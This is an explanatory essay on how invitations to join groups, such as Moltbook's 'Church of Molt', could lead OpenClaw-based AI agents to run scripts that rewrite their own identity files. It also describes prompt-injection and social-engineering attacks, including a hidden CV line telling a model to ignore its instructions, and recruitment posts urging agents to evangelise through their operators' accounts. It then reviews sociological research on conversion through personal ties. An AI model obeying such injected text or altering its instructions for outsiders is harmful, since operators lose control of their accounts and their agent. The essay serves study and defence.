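# Group membership as a way to lead AI agents into unsafe actions

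## What is an AI agent, and how could an invitation to join a group endanger it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes replies, an agent can also run commands on a computer, edit files and send messages, often while nobody is watching. The person or organisation that runs an agent, called its operator, bears the consequences of what it does. Agents now meet other agents in shared workspaces and on public forums, where they sometimes read invitations to join groups. In January 2026 a "church" for AI agents asked prospective members to run a script that rewrote their instructions. Many sociologists of religion hold that people often join a movement through personal ties and come to believe in it later. If agents behave similarly, a friendly group could get them to do things that a stranger could not.

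The best-known meeting place is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where agents post, comment and vote while people watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026, and *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported more than 1.6 million registered agents by early February. That figure overstates the site's size. The security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database, and one of its researchers had told his own agent to register a million accounts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) reports about 185,000 active agents, more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments, which gives a better idea of the real traffic. Outsiders can't tell whether a given post comes from an agent, a person posing as one, or an agent whose owner suggested the topic. Meta announced in March that it was buying the site, as reported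 in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026).

Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software created by Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's machine, where it can access files directly and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal. OpenClaw sends text to a language model made by another company, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and sends back the results. The model keeps no record between calls, so OpenClaw has to include anything the model should take into account in the text it sends, which engineers call the context.

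### One waking cycle

An agent needs a message from its operator or a timer to start it. In spring 2026, the timer went off every thirty minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. The developers have since turned these "heartbeats" into ordinary scheduled jobs, but a first setup still creates a proactive check every thirty minutes, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. An agent on that schedule can act 48 times a day without anyone sending it a message.

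On the first turn of a new session, OpenClaw copies several text files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The files listed in OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* include AGENTS.md, which holds operating instructions; USER.md, a profile of the user; MEMORY.md, the agent's long-term memory, if it has any; and SOUL.md, which sets the agent's persona, boundaries and tone. SOUL.md is the identity file, and OpenClaw treats it as the high-priority layer of instructions, meant for goals and general behaviour rather than individual requests. The agent doesn't choose whether to read it, because the file is "already there when it starts thinking", as Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's account of running such agents, puts it.

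The agent can also edit this file. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the text a new agent starts from, calls the file "yours to evolve" and says the agent should tell the user about any change.

By default, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* keeps an agent's memory in a file of raw notes for each day and a curated long-term file that loads only in private sessions with the operator. The template warns that "mental notes do not survive a restart" and encourages the agent to write lessons into AGENTS.md itself. An agent that follows this advice routinely writes part of its own future instructions.

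Then the agent fetches any waiting emails, chat messages, web pages, and new forum posts, which all enter the same context as the instructions. The model responds with text or a request to use a tool, and the core tools let it read, write, and edit files and run commands. OpenClaw executes the request and adds the result to the context, and this repeats until the model has nothing left to do. Under the AGENTS.md template, the agent should ask before taking any public or outbound action that the user did not request, and should confirm anything destructive. But these limits are part of the prompt, so they work only to the extent that the model follows them. An operator who wants a firmer limit has to set it in the software. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* notes that sandboxing, which confines commands to a sealed-off environment, is off until the operator turns it on.

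Before it stops, the agent may save notes to files. Eventually the software clears the working conversation, which is called a context reset, and the agent keeps only what is in the files. In spring 2026, OpenClaw did this by default at four o'clock every morning. By November, OpenClaw's *Session management* described a new default, in which conversations continue until the user resets them and the software condenses older material as they grow. Daily resets and resets after a period of inactivity remain as options. Condensing also loses detail, so the files matter under either setting.

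### How an invitation outlasts its conversation

Suppose an agent reads a forum post inviting it to join a group by running a command that adds a paragraph to SOUL.md, and the agent runs it. At four the next morning, the reset clears the conversation, including the post, the agent's reasons for accepting, and any doubts it expressed. The paragraph remains in SOUL.md, and at the start of the next session OpenClaw copies it into the system prompt next to the operator's own lines.

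The paragraph also has a different status once it is in the identity file. OpenClaw wraps text that it fetches from outside in markers that label it as external and untrusted, but it gives the agent the identity file as part of its standing instructions, with no such label. The agent therefore receives a stranger's suggestion as part of the description of who it is.

A group could gain the same lasting influence through other files. In spring 2026, the heartbeat directed the agent to a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, with the instruction "Follow it strictly". The checklist was an ordinary file in the agent's workspace, and an added line about reading the group's new posts would have been repeated at every heartbeat. The scheduled jobs that replaced this setup have a private scratch note, which the agent can still update during a run. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports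 this mechanism in experiments where agents copied ideas that were spreading among them into their own files, and the ideas survived context resets.

An operator who notices the change can undo it, especially if they keep the backup that OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* recommends. Noticing it is harder, because the request that the agent report changes to SOUL.md is in SOUL.md itself, and a script that overwrites the file can remove it.

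In the meantime, the agent keeps all its access. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, observes that whoever manipulates an agent may gain every permission it already had, including access to inboxes, calendars, files and connected services. So accepting an invitation on a frivolous forum can lead to damage elsewhere, such as in the operator's email.

### Prompt injection and social engineering

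Security researchers use the term prompt injection for attacks of this general kind, in which an agent wrongly treats text from an outside source as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. The trick works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and enforces no boundary between them. Database programmers solved a similar problem by separating commands from data so that the database can never execute the data. David C thinks models will probably never get an equally complete fix.

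The older term, social engineering, comes from attacks on people. The glossary entry *social engineering* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as deceiving someone into giving up information or access, in one version "by associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust". For example, a caller claims to be from the IT department and asks an employee to read out a password. The employee understands that this is a request, not an order from the boss, but finds it reasonable because of who the caller claims to be.

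Prompt injection passes text off as instructions, so the agent is mistaken about whose words it should follow. Social engineering instead gives the agent a reason to comply, so it can succeed even when the agent knows the message is a request from an outsider.

In practice, attackers mix the two, and people use the terms loosely. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection "a type of social engineering". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. It reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email mentions last Thursday's meeting, lists ordinary office chores, and claims that the assistant has full authorisation to process employee profiles. The quoted text contains no order to ignore the model's instructions. The attack worked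 half the time in testing. Filters that look for malicious text usually miss such a message because recognising it is about as hard as recognising a lie.

An invitation to join a group can be entirely truthful. The members may really be agents, the group may really exist, and the script may do exactly what the invitation describes. A filter would then have no forged instruction to find, and the operator's safety would depend on whether the agent judges that joining is worth the downsides.

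### Belief, label and action

Groups usually ask something of those who join. A membership ritual is an act that a group requires or expects of its new or existing members. A costly commitment is an act, done to join or stay in a group, that gives up something of value or is hard to undo. Posting a set greeting is a ritual that gives up almost nothing. Handing over a password to gain admission is both a ritual and a costly commitment. When an agent makes such a commitment, the loss falls mostly on its operator, who loses control of the password, pays the bill, or finds the assigned task undone.

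People can easily read too much into what an agent writes about a group, so it helps to distinguish three things an agent may do. It may express a belief, for instance by posting that the group's teachings are true. It may accept a label by describing itself as a member. Or it may take a risky action, such as running a script it has not inspected, sending out credentials, or abandoning its operator's work.

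When an agent voices a belief, that is weak evidence of anything, because language models readily imitate the text around them. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, told Huamani that an agent sent to post on Moltbook will write something very like a Reddit comment with AI tropes attached. Adopting a label also does no immediate harm. But a label in the agent's identity file is loaded again in later sessions and might make the group's next request more persuasive, which experiments could test. Only the risky action harms the operator directly, and it leaves firmer evidence in command logs and altered files.

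An agent can express belief in a group, carry the group's label in its identity file, and act on the group's instructions in any combination. It can praise a group at length but refuse to run its script. It can also run the script without having expressed any belief, and the script then writes the label into the identity file.

The central question is whether social ties to a group make an agent more likely to take a risky action than a plain request would. If an agent runs a script for another agent it has befriended, the friendship may not be the reason, since it might have run the script for anyone. There is also no standard figure for how often outsiders succeed. OpenClaw cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, in which an attack counted as a success only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against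 Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. The same page cites published rates above 80% for attackers who adapt to the defence they face.

A fair test of whether a group tie makes an agent more likely to run an unsafe script gives the same model the same request twice, once from a group member with whom it has a tie and once from a stranger, and compares how often it complies. If 30 agents in 100 comply with the group member and 28 with the stranger, the problem is that agents run scripts at all, and the operator should restrict scripts. If the figures are 30 and 2, the tie explains most of the compliance, and the operator has reason to care whom the agent associates with. Even this comparison can mislead, because a friend has usually sent more messages than a stranger, asked more often, and offered more assurance that the script is safe. An experimenter has to hold all of these equal before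 attributing the difference to the tie.

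## What did the Church of Molt ask agents to do, and how many did it?

The Church of Molt, whose religion is called Crustafarianism, opened on Moltbook on 29 January 2026, one day after the forum itself. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) dates the founding post to 20:40 UTC. The post announced that 63 of 64 "Prophet" seats remained. To take one, an agent had to run a script that wrote the church's teachings into its identity file. The church later counted more than 500 members. Independent evidence suggests a much smaller membership, and no public log shows which agents ran the script or whether their operators told them to.

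The founding agent's operator says the agent built the church overnight. That is technically possible, since an agent with command-line access and a hosting account can register a domain and put up a website. But the website would look the same if the operator had asked for a church or written a prophet's persona into SOUL.md.

The press mostly covered the doctrine. Fortune (2026) mentioned five tenets and a guiding text, "The Book of Molt". In an early version, the tenets were Memory is Sacred, The Soul is Mutable, Serve Without Subservience, The Heartbeat is Prayer, and Context is Consciousness. The second tenet encourages agents to edit themselves, as the initiation did, and the fourth treats the timer that wakes an OpenClaw agent as a form of prayer. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) records that agents on the forum added a lobster god called Lorb and a doctrine of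 survival through SOUL.md backups.

### What joining involved

The church packaged its initiation as a skill, OpenClaw's version of a plug-in. The programmer Willison (2026) explained that week that a skill is a zip file of instructions with optional scripts, and that the scripts can steal the user's cryptocurrency. To join, an agent downloaded the package from ClawHub, the public registry for skills, and ran the joining script inside it.

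ClawHub's *Church of Molt* (2026), a security scan dated 10 May, quotes the important parts of that script. The script sends the agent's name and a first verse to the church's server and stores the key it returns, which the agent needs to submit more verses. It also adds a section to SOUL.md, creating the file if the workspace has none, and writes a note about the initiation into the memory folder. The added text contains the tenets and the agent's new identity as a member. An early version addressed the agent directly as an awakened agent that had joined the congregation.

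Papadopoulos and colleagues report that the command overwrites SOUL.md and the agent's memory. But the code that ClawHub scanned appends to SOUL.md, so the operator's own lines would remain. The two accounts may describe different versions. Appending is easier to undo, because the operator can delete one section. It may also be harder to notice, because the agent keeps most of its old instructions.

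By spring, new members also had to contribute a first verse to the "Great Book", which Implexa's *Church of Molt*, a third-party copy of the later instructions, describes as "required for membership". ClawHub's *Church of Molt*, the registry's copy of the instructions, lists all 64 prophet seats as taken, so newcomers joined as "Devout Crustafarians" instead. The later instructions also had a new list of tenets that left out "The Soul is Mutable", although the script still edited SOUL.md.

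The verse is a membership ritual that takes almost no effort. Agents can write their own, but the script apparently submits a default if they don't. Changing SOUL.md is a bigger commitment, and it wasn't technically necessary for joining. A second church package on the registry also registers the agent and saves its key, but doesn't change SOUL.md. According to ClawHub, that package writes the tenets to a separate file, and only if the user turns that option on.

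Security tools disagreed about the main package. Its registry page, molteper's *Church of Molt*, shows "benign" ratings from the malware service VirusTotal and from OpenClaw's own scanner, which reported high confidence. The later scan, from May, raised a warning. Both OpenClaw's scanner and the May scan found that the script broadly matched its stated purpose and noted the changes to the agent's files. The May scan treated a lasting change to an agent's identity as a reason for caution even when it is disclosed.

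### How many agents joined?

The Implexa copy gives the church's own figures as 64 prophets, more than 500 congregation members and more than 600 verses. These figures are hard to rely on because a person could probably register by hand, or do so fifty times under different names. The script registers by sending the church's server a name, a verse and a short proof string, and anyone can read the code that produces them.

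In spring, ClawHub's page for the package showed about 2,700 downloads but only four users who had ever reported installing it. OpenClaw defines the install count as unique users who have reported at least one install from the command line. This count is a minimum, because users who are not logged in report nothing, as OpenClaw's *Telemetry* explains, and others can switch reporting off. The download count could include downloads by curious people, security researchers and automated copying. Neither number counts runs of the joining script, which is a separate step after installation.

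Activity on the forum was also modest. Zhang and colleagues found that by 5 February the Crustafarianism submolt (Moltbook's word for a topic community) had 153 posts and 51 subscribers. Their data cover 27,269 agents, so about one agent in 535 had subscribed. Li searched the whole forum for related words and found church content in 0.51% of posts before a shutdown in early February and 0.18% afterwards. Subscribing to the submolt was separate from joining the church, so these figures measure interest more than membership.

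### Who spread the invitation?

If the church had spread from agent to agent, its members would have recruited other agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues call an idea that spreads this way a mind virus. Their work is mostly controlled experiments, but an appendix examines 1.4 million Moltbook posts collected up to 18 March.

The researchers first discarded posts about one heavily spammed crypto token, which halved the total. They then searched for phrases such as "you must share" and "modify your soul", which left about 35,000 posts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these as attempts to propagate something, and only about 400 authors had written them. The researchers then looked for related posts by matching links or unusual words, identical runs of ten words, and similar meanings. The three methods produced essentially the same clusters, and in each cluster one agent or a few agents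 had written most of the posts.

The church was a partial exception. One agent wrote most of its posts too, but other agents' activity looked less scripted and continued briefly after the main poster slowed down. However, other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts that included the install instruction. Converts that recruited others would probably have repeated that instruction, so there can't have been many of them posting on Moltbook.

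The church wanted its members to recruit. One post, addressed to "the 45", called on them to spread the "Clawspel" on Discord servers, Slack workspaces and their operators' social networks, and to treat any agent asking about memory, identity or purpose as a potential recruit. An agent that obeyed would have used its operator's accounts to evangelise, which imposes more on the operator than writing a verse does.

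A campaign for a submolt called m/askmoltys used a cruder method. Its posts invited agents to write about daily life with their humans, told them to paste the full invitation at the end of every future post and save that rule in memory, and gave technical instructions for posting. Seven accounts, probably controlled by one person, published at the same regular intervals. Some other agents copied the invitation, so the campaign achieved one hop (the passage of a mind virus from an agent that has adopted it to one that has not). Papadopoulos and colleagues found no second hop, and the submolt went quiet soon after the seven accounts stopped.

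The church therefore attracted more independent posting than a campaign with an explicit copying rule. Human curiosity may explain this. The church was famous on the ordinary internet, where people were sharing its installation steps for others to give to their agents. An operator who found the joke funny could have told an agent to join, and the agent's later posts about the church would then look as if it had been converted.

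The appendix is good evidence against a long chain of converts on Moltbook, but much weaker evidence about the number of installations, because an agent could have run the script without posting about it.

### Did people direct the posts?

Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from agents that people were prompting. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, but a person can prompt it at any time, which makes the intervals less even. Li measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. The account that founded the church was in the human-influenced group.

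This method has a serious problem because Moltbook's instructions changed during the fourteen days Li's data covers. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check-in interval went from four hours to thirty minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted at every check for five days on each schedule would have 30 gaps of 240 minutes and 240 gaps of 30 minutes. Its average gap would be about 53 minutes, with a standard deviation of 66, giving it a score of 1.24. Li's method would classify this agent as human-influenced even though it followed the schedule exactly.

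Automated accounts can also act at irregular intervals for other reasons. Zerhoudi and colleagues found uneven timing in 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents, many of which typically left less than a minute between actions. The researchers took this as a sign of scripts running in bursts.

Li's main check on the method is the shutdown. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and agents needed new login tokens afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that people came back first, because autonomous agents had to wait for their operators to log them in again. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, and attributes this to timer-driven agents needing no reconfiguration and resuming before people did. These explanations contradict each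 other, so the shutdown gives the classification little support.

Li's other arguments about the church are weaker still. Church content became 2.88 times rarer after the restart, which Li reads as dependence on people. This is weak evidence because fads also fade without anyone withdrawing support, and the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's own suggestions to agents, became 3.93 times rarer. Li also considers the founding post's absurd religious style a hallmark of human writing, but Papadopoulos and colleagues note that models left to talk to each other can drift into talk of consciousness and resonance without a person supplying the theme. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a network analysis of the forum, leaves open whether the religious language came from prompt templates, coordination among agents, or both.

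A person probably had some part in the church, if only by giving an agent the access it needed to run a website. The concentration of posts in one account is better evidence that a person directed the church. But an agent could also have posted that much by following a persona that its operator had filled with jokes over months, or one that it had written for itself.

Vote counts are also poor evidence that such messages appealed to agents, because somebody very likely inflated them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most effective attacks on Moltbook were philosophical appeals to "awakening", since posts of that kind had the highest scores. Accounts named SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts. Li found that these accounts and one other produced about a third of all comments in the early data, almost entirely on 5 February. When two of them commented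 on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The highest score was 730,718, about 27 times the number of agents in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, and another post there included working code for sending fifty votes at once.

### Did agents do what posts told them to do?

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) classified 7,173 of 39,026 posts (18.4%) as "action-inducing" because they contained at least one word from a list. The list includes "do", "use" and "should", so a post about what an agent should do about its memory counts the same as one with instructions to run a script. The share of posts with risky instructions was probably much lower.

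Other agents warned against action-inducing posts more often than against other posts, and endorsed them slightly less often. Across all comments, endorsements still outnumbered warnings, and most comments were neither. Manik and Wang sorted the replies by keyword too, and had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction.

Zhang and colleagues examined replies to posts that their software had flagged as attacks. They classed 7.5% of the replies as defensive, 4.9% as compliant and 17.0% as philosophical engagement. The 4.9% describes only what agents wrote, so it doesn't measure how often attacks succeeded.

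### Did Moltbook's groups work as communities?

Agents probably didn't join the church out of friendship, because few seem to have formed friendships on Moltbook. In 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over forty days, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3.3% of interactions between pairs of agents went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Zhang and colleagues put the figure at 4.1%, and Li at about 1%. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the original poster never came back to comment.

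Few submolts had a shared interest to unite their members. Of the 863 communities with at least ten posts, 92.5% covered nearly every topic in similar proportions, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a clear focus in only 12. The chess community, for example, discussed other topics instead of chess. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that taking part in the forum barely changed what agents wrote, and that direct interaction didn't make them more alike.

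This makes the church a poor test of whether social ties can draw agents into demanding commitments. Most agents there had almost no social ties, so a low number of converts would be weak evidence about agents that had worked together for weeks.

Moltbook's own instructions reached agents more reliably than messages from other agents did. An agent that installed Moltbook's skill was supposed to add a recurring step to its checklist, in which it fetched a file from Moltbook's server and followed the instructions in it. An agent that did this let an outside website regularly influence its behaviour, which is arguably a bigger concession than adding the church's tenets to SOUL.md. A person had to verify each agent's account, so operators generally knew about this arrangement.

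Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to study how agents' behavior changed when the text did. After Moltbook capped the activity of new agents on 8 February, the average number of actions they took on their first day fell from about 33 to 4. In early March, Moltbook redesigned its checklist to tell agents not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. General advice to upvote good comments had little visible effect. After upvoting became a checklist step, the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

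Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits and explicit checklist steps change behaviour while soft guidance does not. The evidence for hard limits is strong, but a limit that the server enforces works whether or not an agent reads the instructions. The evidence for checklist steps is mixed. The redesign also made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, yet agents took part in 12.7% of the threads they started afterwards, compared with 13.1% before. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, so they could have missed a slower effect.

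The evidence needed to find out why an agent joined the church is missing. A researcher would need the agent's command log, its SOUL.md from before and after it joined, and the messages it had received beforehand. The church's server may hold a list of names and registration times, but even a complete list would not show whether an agent joined in response to another agent's post or because its operator had typed "go and join the lobster church".

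## How do people join religious movements through personal ties?

In the early 1960s, two graduate students, Lofland and Stark, watched a small religious group on the American West Coast win some of its first converts. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), they concluded that recruits became attached to members before they fully accepted the doctrine, and that in the end "conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". They included personal ties in a theory with seven conditions, most of which did badly in later tests. The finding about ties has held up much better, although it is still unclear how often a tie causes someone to join.

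### Watching a group recruit

The group taught that God would restore the world to the conditions of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark changed the names, but the group was the American branch of the Unification Church, the Korean movement whose followers the press later called "Moonies". Its missionary, whom they call Miss Lee, arrived in 1959 and won five fully committed converts in two years. Another 15 people had converted by mid-1963.

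Lofland and Stark gathered most of their material between early 1962 and mid-1963 by taking part in the group's life. They also interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and people who had shown some interest but had not joined. They counted 21 converts and had complete information on 15.

It was hard to decide who counted as a convert, because anyone can claim to believe. Members thought that several people who professed the faith were insincere. Lofland and Stark therefore distinguished two degrees of conversion. Verbal converts professed a belief that core members accepted as sincere, but took no active part. Total converts also acted on their belief, typically by living together, paying their wages into a common fund, and spending all their spare time recruiting. Lofland and Stark called a total convert a "deployable agent", meaning someone who had put their life at the group's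 disposal.

### The seven conditions

According to the theory, a person becomes a total convert only when all seven of the following conditions hold. Lester, who converted at 25 and later recruited others, illustrates most of them.

1. The person has felt acute tension for a long time, usually because life falls far short of what they hoped for. Lester believed he was destined to revive his church single-handedly. He was also living with a man and could neither accept his homosexuality nor give it up.
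2. The person sees problems in religious terms, rather than psychiatric or political ones. Lester had entered a Lutheran seminary after a series of experiences that he took to be contact with spirits.
3. The person is a religious seeker, who finds conventional religion inadequate and is looking for something better. Lester had moved on to Spiritualist groups, but they seemed uninterested in larger theological questions.
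4. The person meets the group at a turning point, when old commitments have ended or are failing. Lester had left the seminary and was losing interest in his graduate course in linguistics.
5. The person forms an affective bond, a tie of liking or friendship, with at least one member, or already has one. Lester became strongly attached to Miss Lee.
6. The person has no outside ties strong enough to hold them back. Many people in local religious circles knew and appreciated Lester, but none was a close friend, and his relations with his parents and step-parents were strained.
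7. The person has intensive interaction with total converts, which means daily or even hourly contact. The first six conditions are enough for verbal conversion, and this one turns a verbal convert into a total convert.

Lester's case shows that belief could lag well behind attachment. Some weeks after turning his life over to Miss Lee, he told an observer that he had not entirely reconciled her doctrine with his intellect, but that she kept answering his questions, so he was beginning to resolve the problems he had found in it.

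The last condition is clearest in the case of Elmer. He and four friends and neighbours told Miss Lee that they believed, but did little about it for many months. Then she and Elmer moved into the house of two of the others, a few dozen yards from the homes of the remaining two. With Miss Lee around every day, all five came to commit themselves fully to the group.

Lofland and Stark compared the conditions to a funnel, because each one leaves fewer people who could still convert. If half the population met each condition and the conditions were independent, only one person in 128 would meet all seven. Tension, a religious outlook and seeking are predispositions. The other four depend on timing and on how the recruit and the people around them interact. The conditions need not arise in the order listed, since a friendship may be years old before it matters.

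People dropped out at different points. One former soldier alternated between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, unable to decide whether his problem was religious or medical. A newly married student grew close to Lester and Miss Lee and began to accept the doctrine, but his wife was uncomfortable at meetings. One night he came in crying and said he was leaving, although he still thought the message was probably true. His belief faded only months later. This is good evidence for the theory because his ties changed his behaviour while his belief stayed much the same.

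All the available data on the converts fitted the model, but this result is weaker than it sounds because Lofland and Stark built the model from these same people and had no comparison group. Many people who were lonely, troubled, religious and at a turning point must have befriended a member of some sect without joining it, and a study of 15 converts leaves them out.

### Which conditions survived

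*The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) tested the theory on Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half, and he and Phillips analysed 504 testimonies from its newspaper, 330 of which had enough detail to test several of the theory's conditions. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) then compared ten case studies, including this one and the original.

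| Condition | Nichiren Shoshu (Snow and Phillips) | Ten groups (Greil and Rudy) |
|---|---|---|
| Acute tension | Common, but not necessary | Set aside, because most evidence comes from converts' memories |
| Religious view of problems | 22% of converts | Set aside, because almost any two world views share something |
| Religious seeking | 22% of converts | Present in 6 |
| Turning point | 72% mentioned a possible one | Set aside, because most evidence comes from converts' memories |
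| Affective bond | Essential | Present in 8 |
| Weak outside ties | Not necessary | Present in 6 |
| Intensive interaction | Essential | Present in 9, with no evidence on the other |

Tension looks less important when converts are compared with other people. The Buddhist converts recalled about three personal problems each, but in a 1957 survey of American adults, about 75% reported problems raising their children and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. Some converts also discovered their problems only after joining. One man said he had thought he was "pretty cool" until chanting showed him that his life had been "just a dead thing". Greil and Rudy add that Max Heirich found high tension among Catholic Pentecostal converts, but about as much in a matched sample of other people.

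The evidence is mixed. In *The "Moonies"*, a psychiatric survey of 237 Unification Church members, respondents reported significantly more distress before conversion than after, but these reports again depend on memory. Better evidence comes from the psychiatrist Marc Galanter, who measured well-being during a Unification Church workshop and found that guests scored lower than a matched group of outsiders. Tension may therefore make people more likely to explore a movement, even if many convert without it.

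Turning points have a similar problem. Many Buddhist converts mentioned a divorce or a lost job, but the event they called the turning point in their lives had usually happened after they joined. One nurse, for example, named a convention she had attended as a member.

The condition about outside ties holds only for some groups. Nichiren Shoshu encouraged members to befriend outsiders, whom it saw as future converts, and some members got on better with their families after joining. Greil and Rudy found that outside ties hindered joining most when the public looked down on a group and membership meant giving up one's job, studies or family life. The attitude of the friend or relative probably explains the difference, since a disapproving mother can hold a recruit back and an approving one may make joining easier. Galanter's workshop data fit this explanation, as guests who considered joining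 the Unification Church but decided against it had more outside affiliations than those who joined.

That leaves affective bonds and intensive interaction. In the chanting group that Snow attended, a spouse, relative, friend or acquaintance had recruited 13 of the 15 most active members. The recruiter was then expected to phone and visit the newcomer, answer questions, help with the chanting and bring them to meetings, which took place four evenings a week. Members were told that a newcomer who lost touch with their recruiter would probably drift away.

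Greil and Rudy also kept both conditions, but they interpreted the evidence generously in their favour. They found two exceptions to the condition on bonds, a study of Mormons and a study of a UFO group, but doubted that the recruits in either had really converted. Snow and Phillips had already made the same argument about the UFO group. But if researchers refuse to call something conversion when there is no bond, the claim that conversion requires a bond becomes hard to disprove. The doubt is also harder to justify for the UFO group, which demanded extremely high commitment and a sharp break with ordinary life. Its recruits accepted these demands although they had almost never formed close ties with members beforehand. Although the group discouraged members from socialising, Greil and Rudy also counted it as a case of intensive interaction because it made its goals the centre of their lives.

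People can evidently make large sacrifices for a group in which they have no friends. These recruits already saw themselves as spiritual seekers and saw joining as the next step in their search. Strong prior interest may partly substitute for friendship.

Lofland himself became less attached to the model. He at first suggested that it applied universally, but Breschel, in *Lofland, John*, reports that he later described it as an example of how to build a model for one particular movement. By 1978 he also doubted that recruits had to be seekers and found the idea of a turning point "troublesome". His larger objection was that the model made converts too passive. His *Becoming a World-Saver Revisited* (1977) calls the original "antiinteractionist", and he began advising students to study how people convert themselves. Snow and Phillips accepted that most converts were interested to begin with,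 but replied that initial interest doesn't explain how a movement becomes the centre of someone's life, or why a person chooses one movement over the many others.

### Do ties cause people to join?

Stark, by contrast, gave ties an even larger role. In his later view, people convert when their attachments to members outweigh their attachments to everyone else. In *Networks of Faith* (1980), he and William Sims Bainbridge looked for evidence in records of meetings between Mormon missionaries and outsiders. Stark recalls in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History* that door-to-door calls had "dismal" results, while meetings that a Mormon friend or relative arranged and hosted led to conversion quite often.

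Stark and Bainbridge concluded that ordinary members, rather than missionaries, do most of the recruiting by befriending outsiders. *Networks and Religion* (2014), a blog post that quotes this conclusion, also describes written advice to Mormons on how to recruit this way. The advice was to play down or avoid religion while the friendship was forming, and to wait until later to mention being Mormon.

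Recruiting through personal ties also affects how fast a movement can grow. People with few outside ties may be the easiest to win over, but they have few friends to bring with them, so the group has to start again with strangers each time. Stark argues that no movement could grow as fast as Mormonism did by recruiting isolated people. To grow that fast, a movement needs converts who lead it to their friends and relatives.

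Friends had recruited 58% of the Buddhist converts and relatives 24%, a total of 82%, while strangers had recruited the other 18%. Figures like these can't show that friendship persuades people to join, though people often read them as proof that it does. Suppose members invite 820 friends and relatives and 180 strangers, and one in ten of each group joins. Friends and relatives would then make up 82% of the recruits even though personal ties had not affected anyone's decision. To measure the effect of personal ties, a researcher also has to count the people who were invited and said no.

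The Mormon records are more useful because they include failed contacts, but the people they compare differ in more than how they met the missionaries. A person who comes to a friend's house to meet missionaries has usually shown some interest already, whereas someone answering the door may have shown none. The friendship may have created that interest, or the Mormon host may have invited only friends who seemed interested. Friends also tend to resemble each other, so two people may join the same movement because they had similar needs or beliefs from the start.

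Taking part in a movement can also create personal ties. Snow and Phillips thought that the recruits brought in by strangers converted only if they later formed a bond with a member. But anyone who attends several meetings a week is likely to make friends there, including people who would have converted anyway.

None of these studies randomly assigned interested people to a friendly host or a stranger while keeping everything else equal. In the paper *Networks and Religion*, which has the same title as the blog post, Everton writes that social scientists are "reasonably confident" that networks are crucial for recruiting and keeping members. That confidence seems justified when it comes to how people come into contact with movements and why they stay in touch. There is less evidence about how many of them would have refused the same invitation from a stranger.

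Snow and Phillips list three ways a personal tie can cause someone to join a movement. A friend can pass on information about the movement, make its message more credible, and add pressure to take it seriously. A poster could also provide the information, but the other two effects depend on the relationship.

### The brainwashing dispute

In the 1970s, much of the public believed instead that new religions brainwashed their recruits. James Richardson's *Conversion* entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society traces the idea to research on political re-education in communist China, American prisoners in the Korean War, and Stalin's purge trials. On this view, the group uses psychological techniques that a young person can hardly resist. Many sociologists came to prefer an account in which recruits weigh their options, try out the role of member, and negotiate what they will have to do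 and believe.

The disagreement over brainwashing had serious consequences. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they gave up the faith. This might look like a rescue if the children had been brainwashed, but it was simply a crime against them if they had joined freely.

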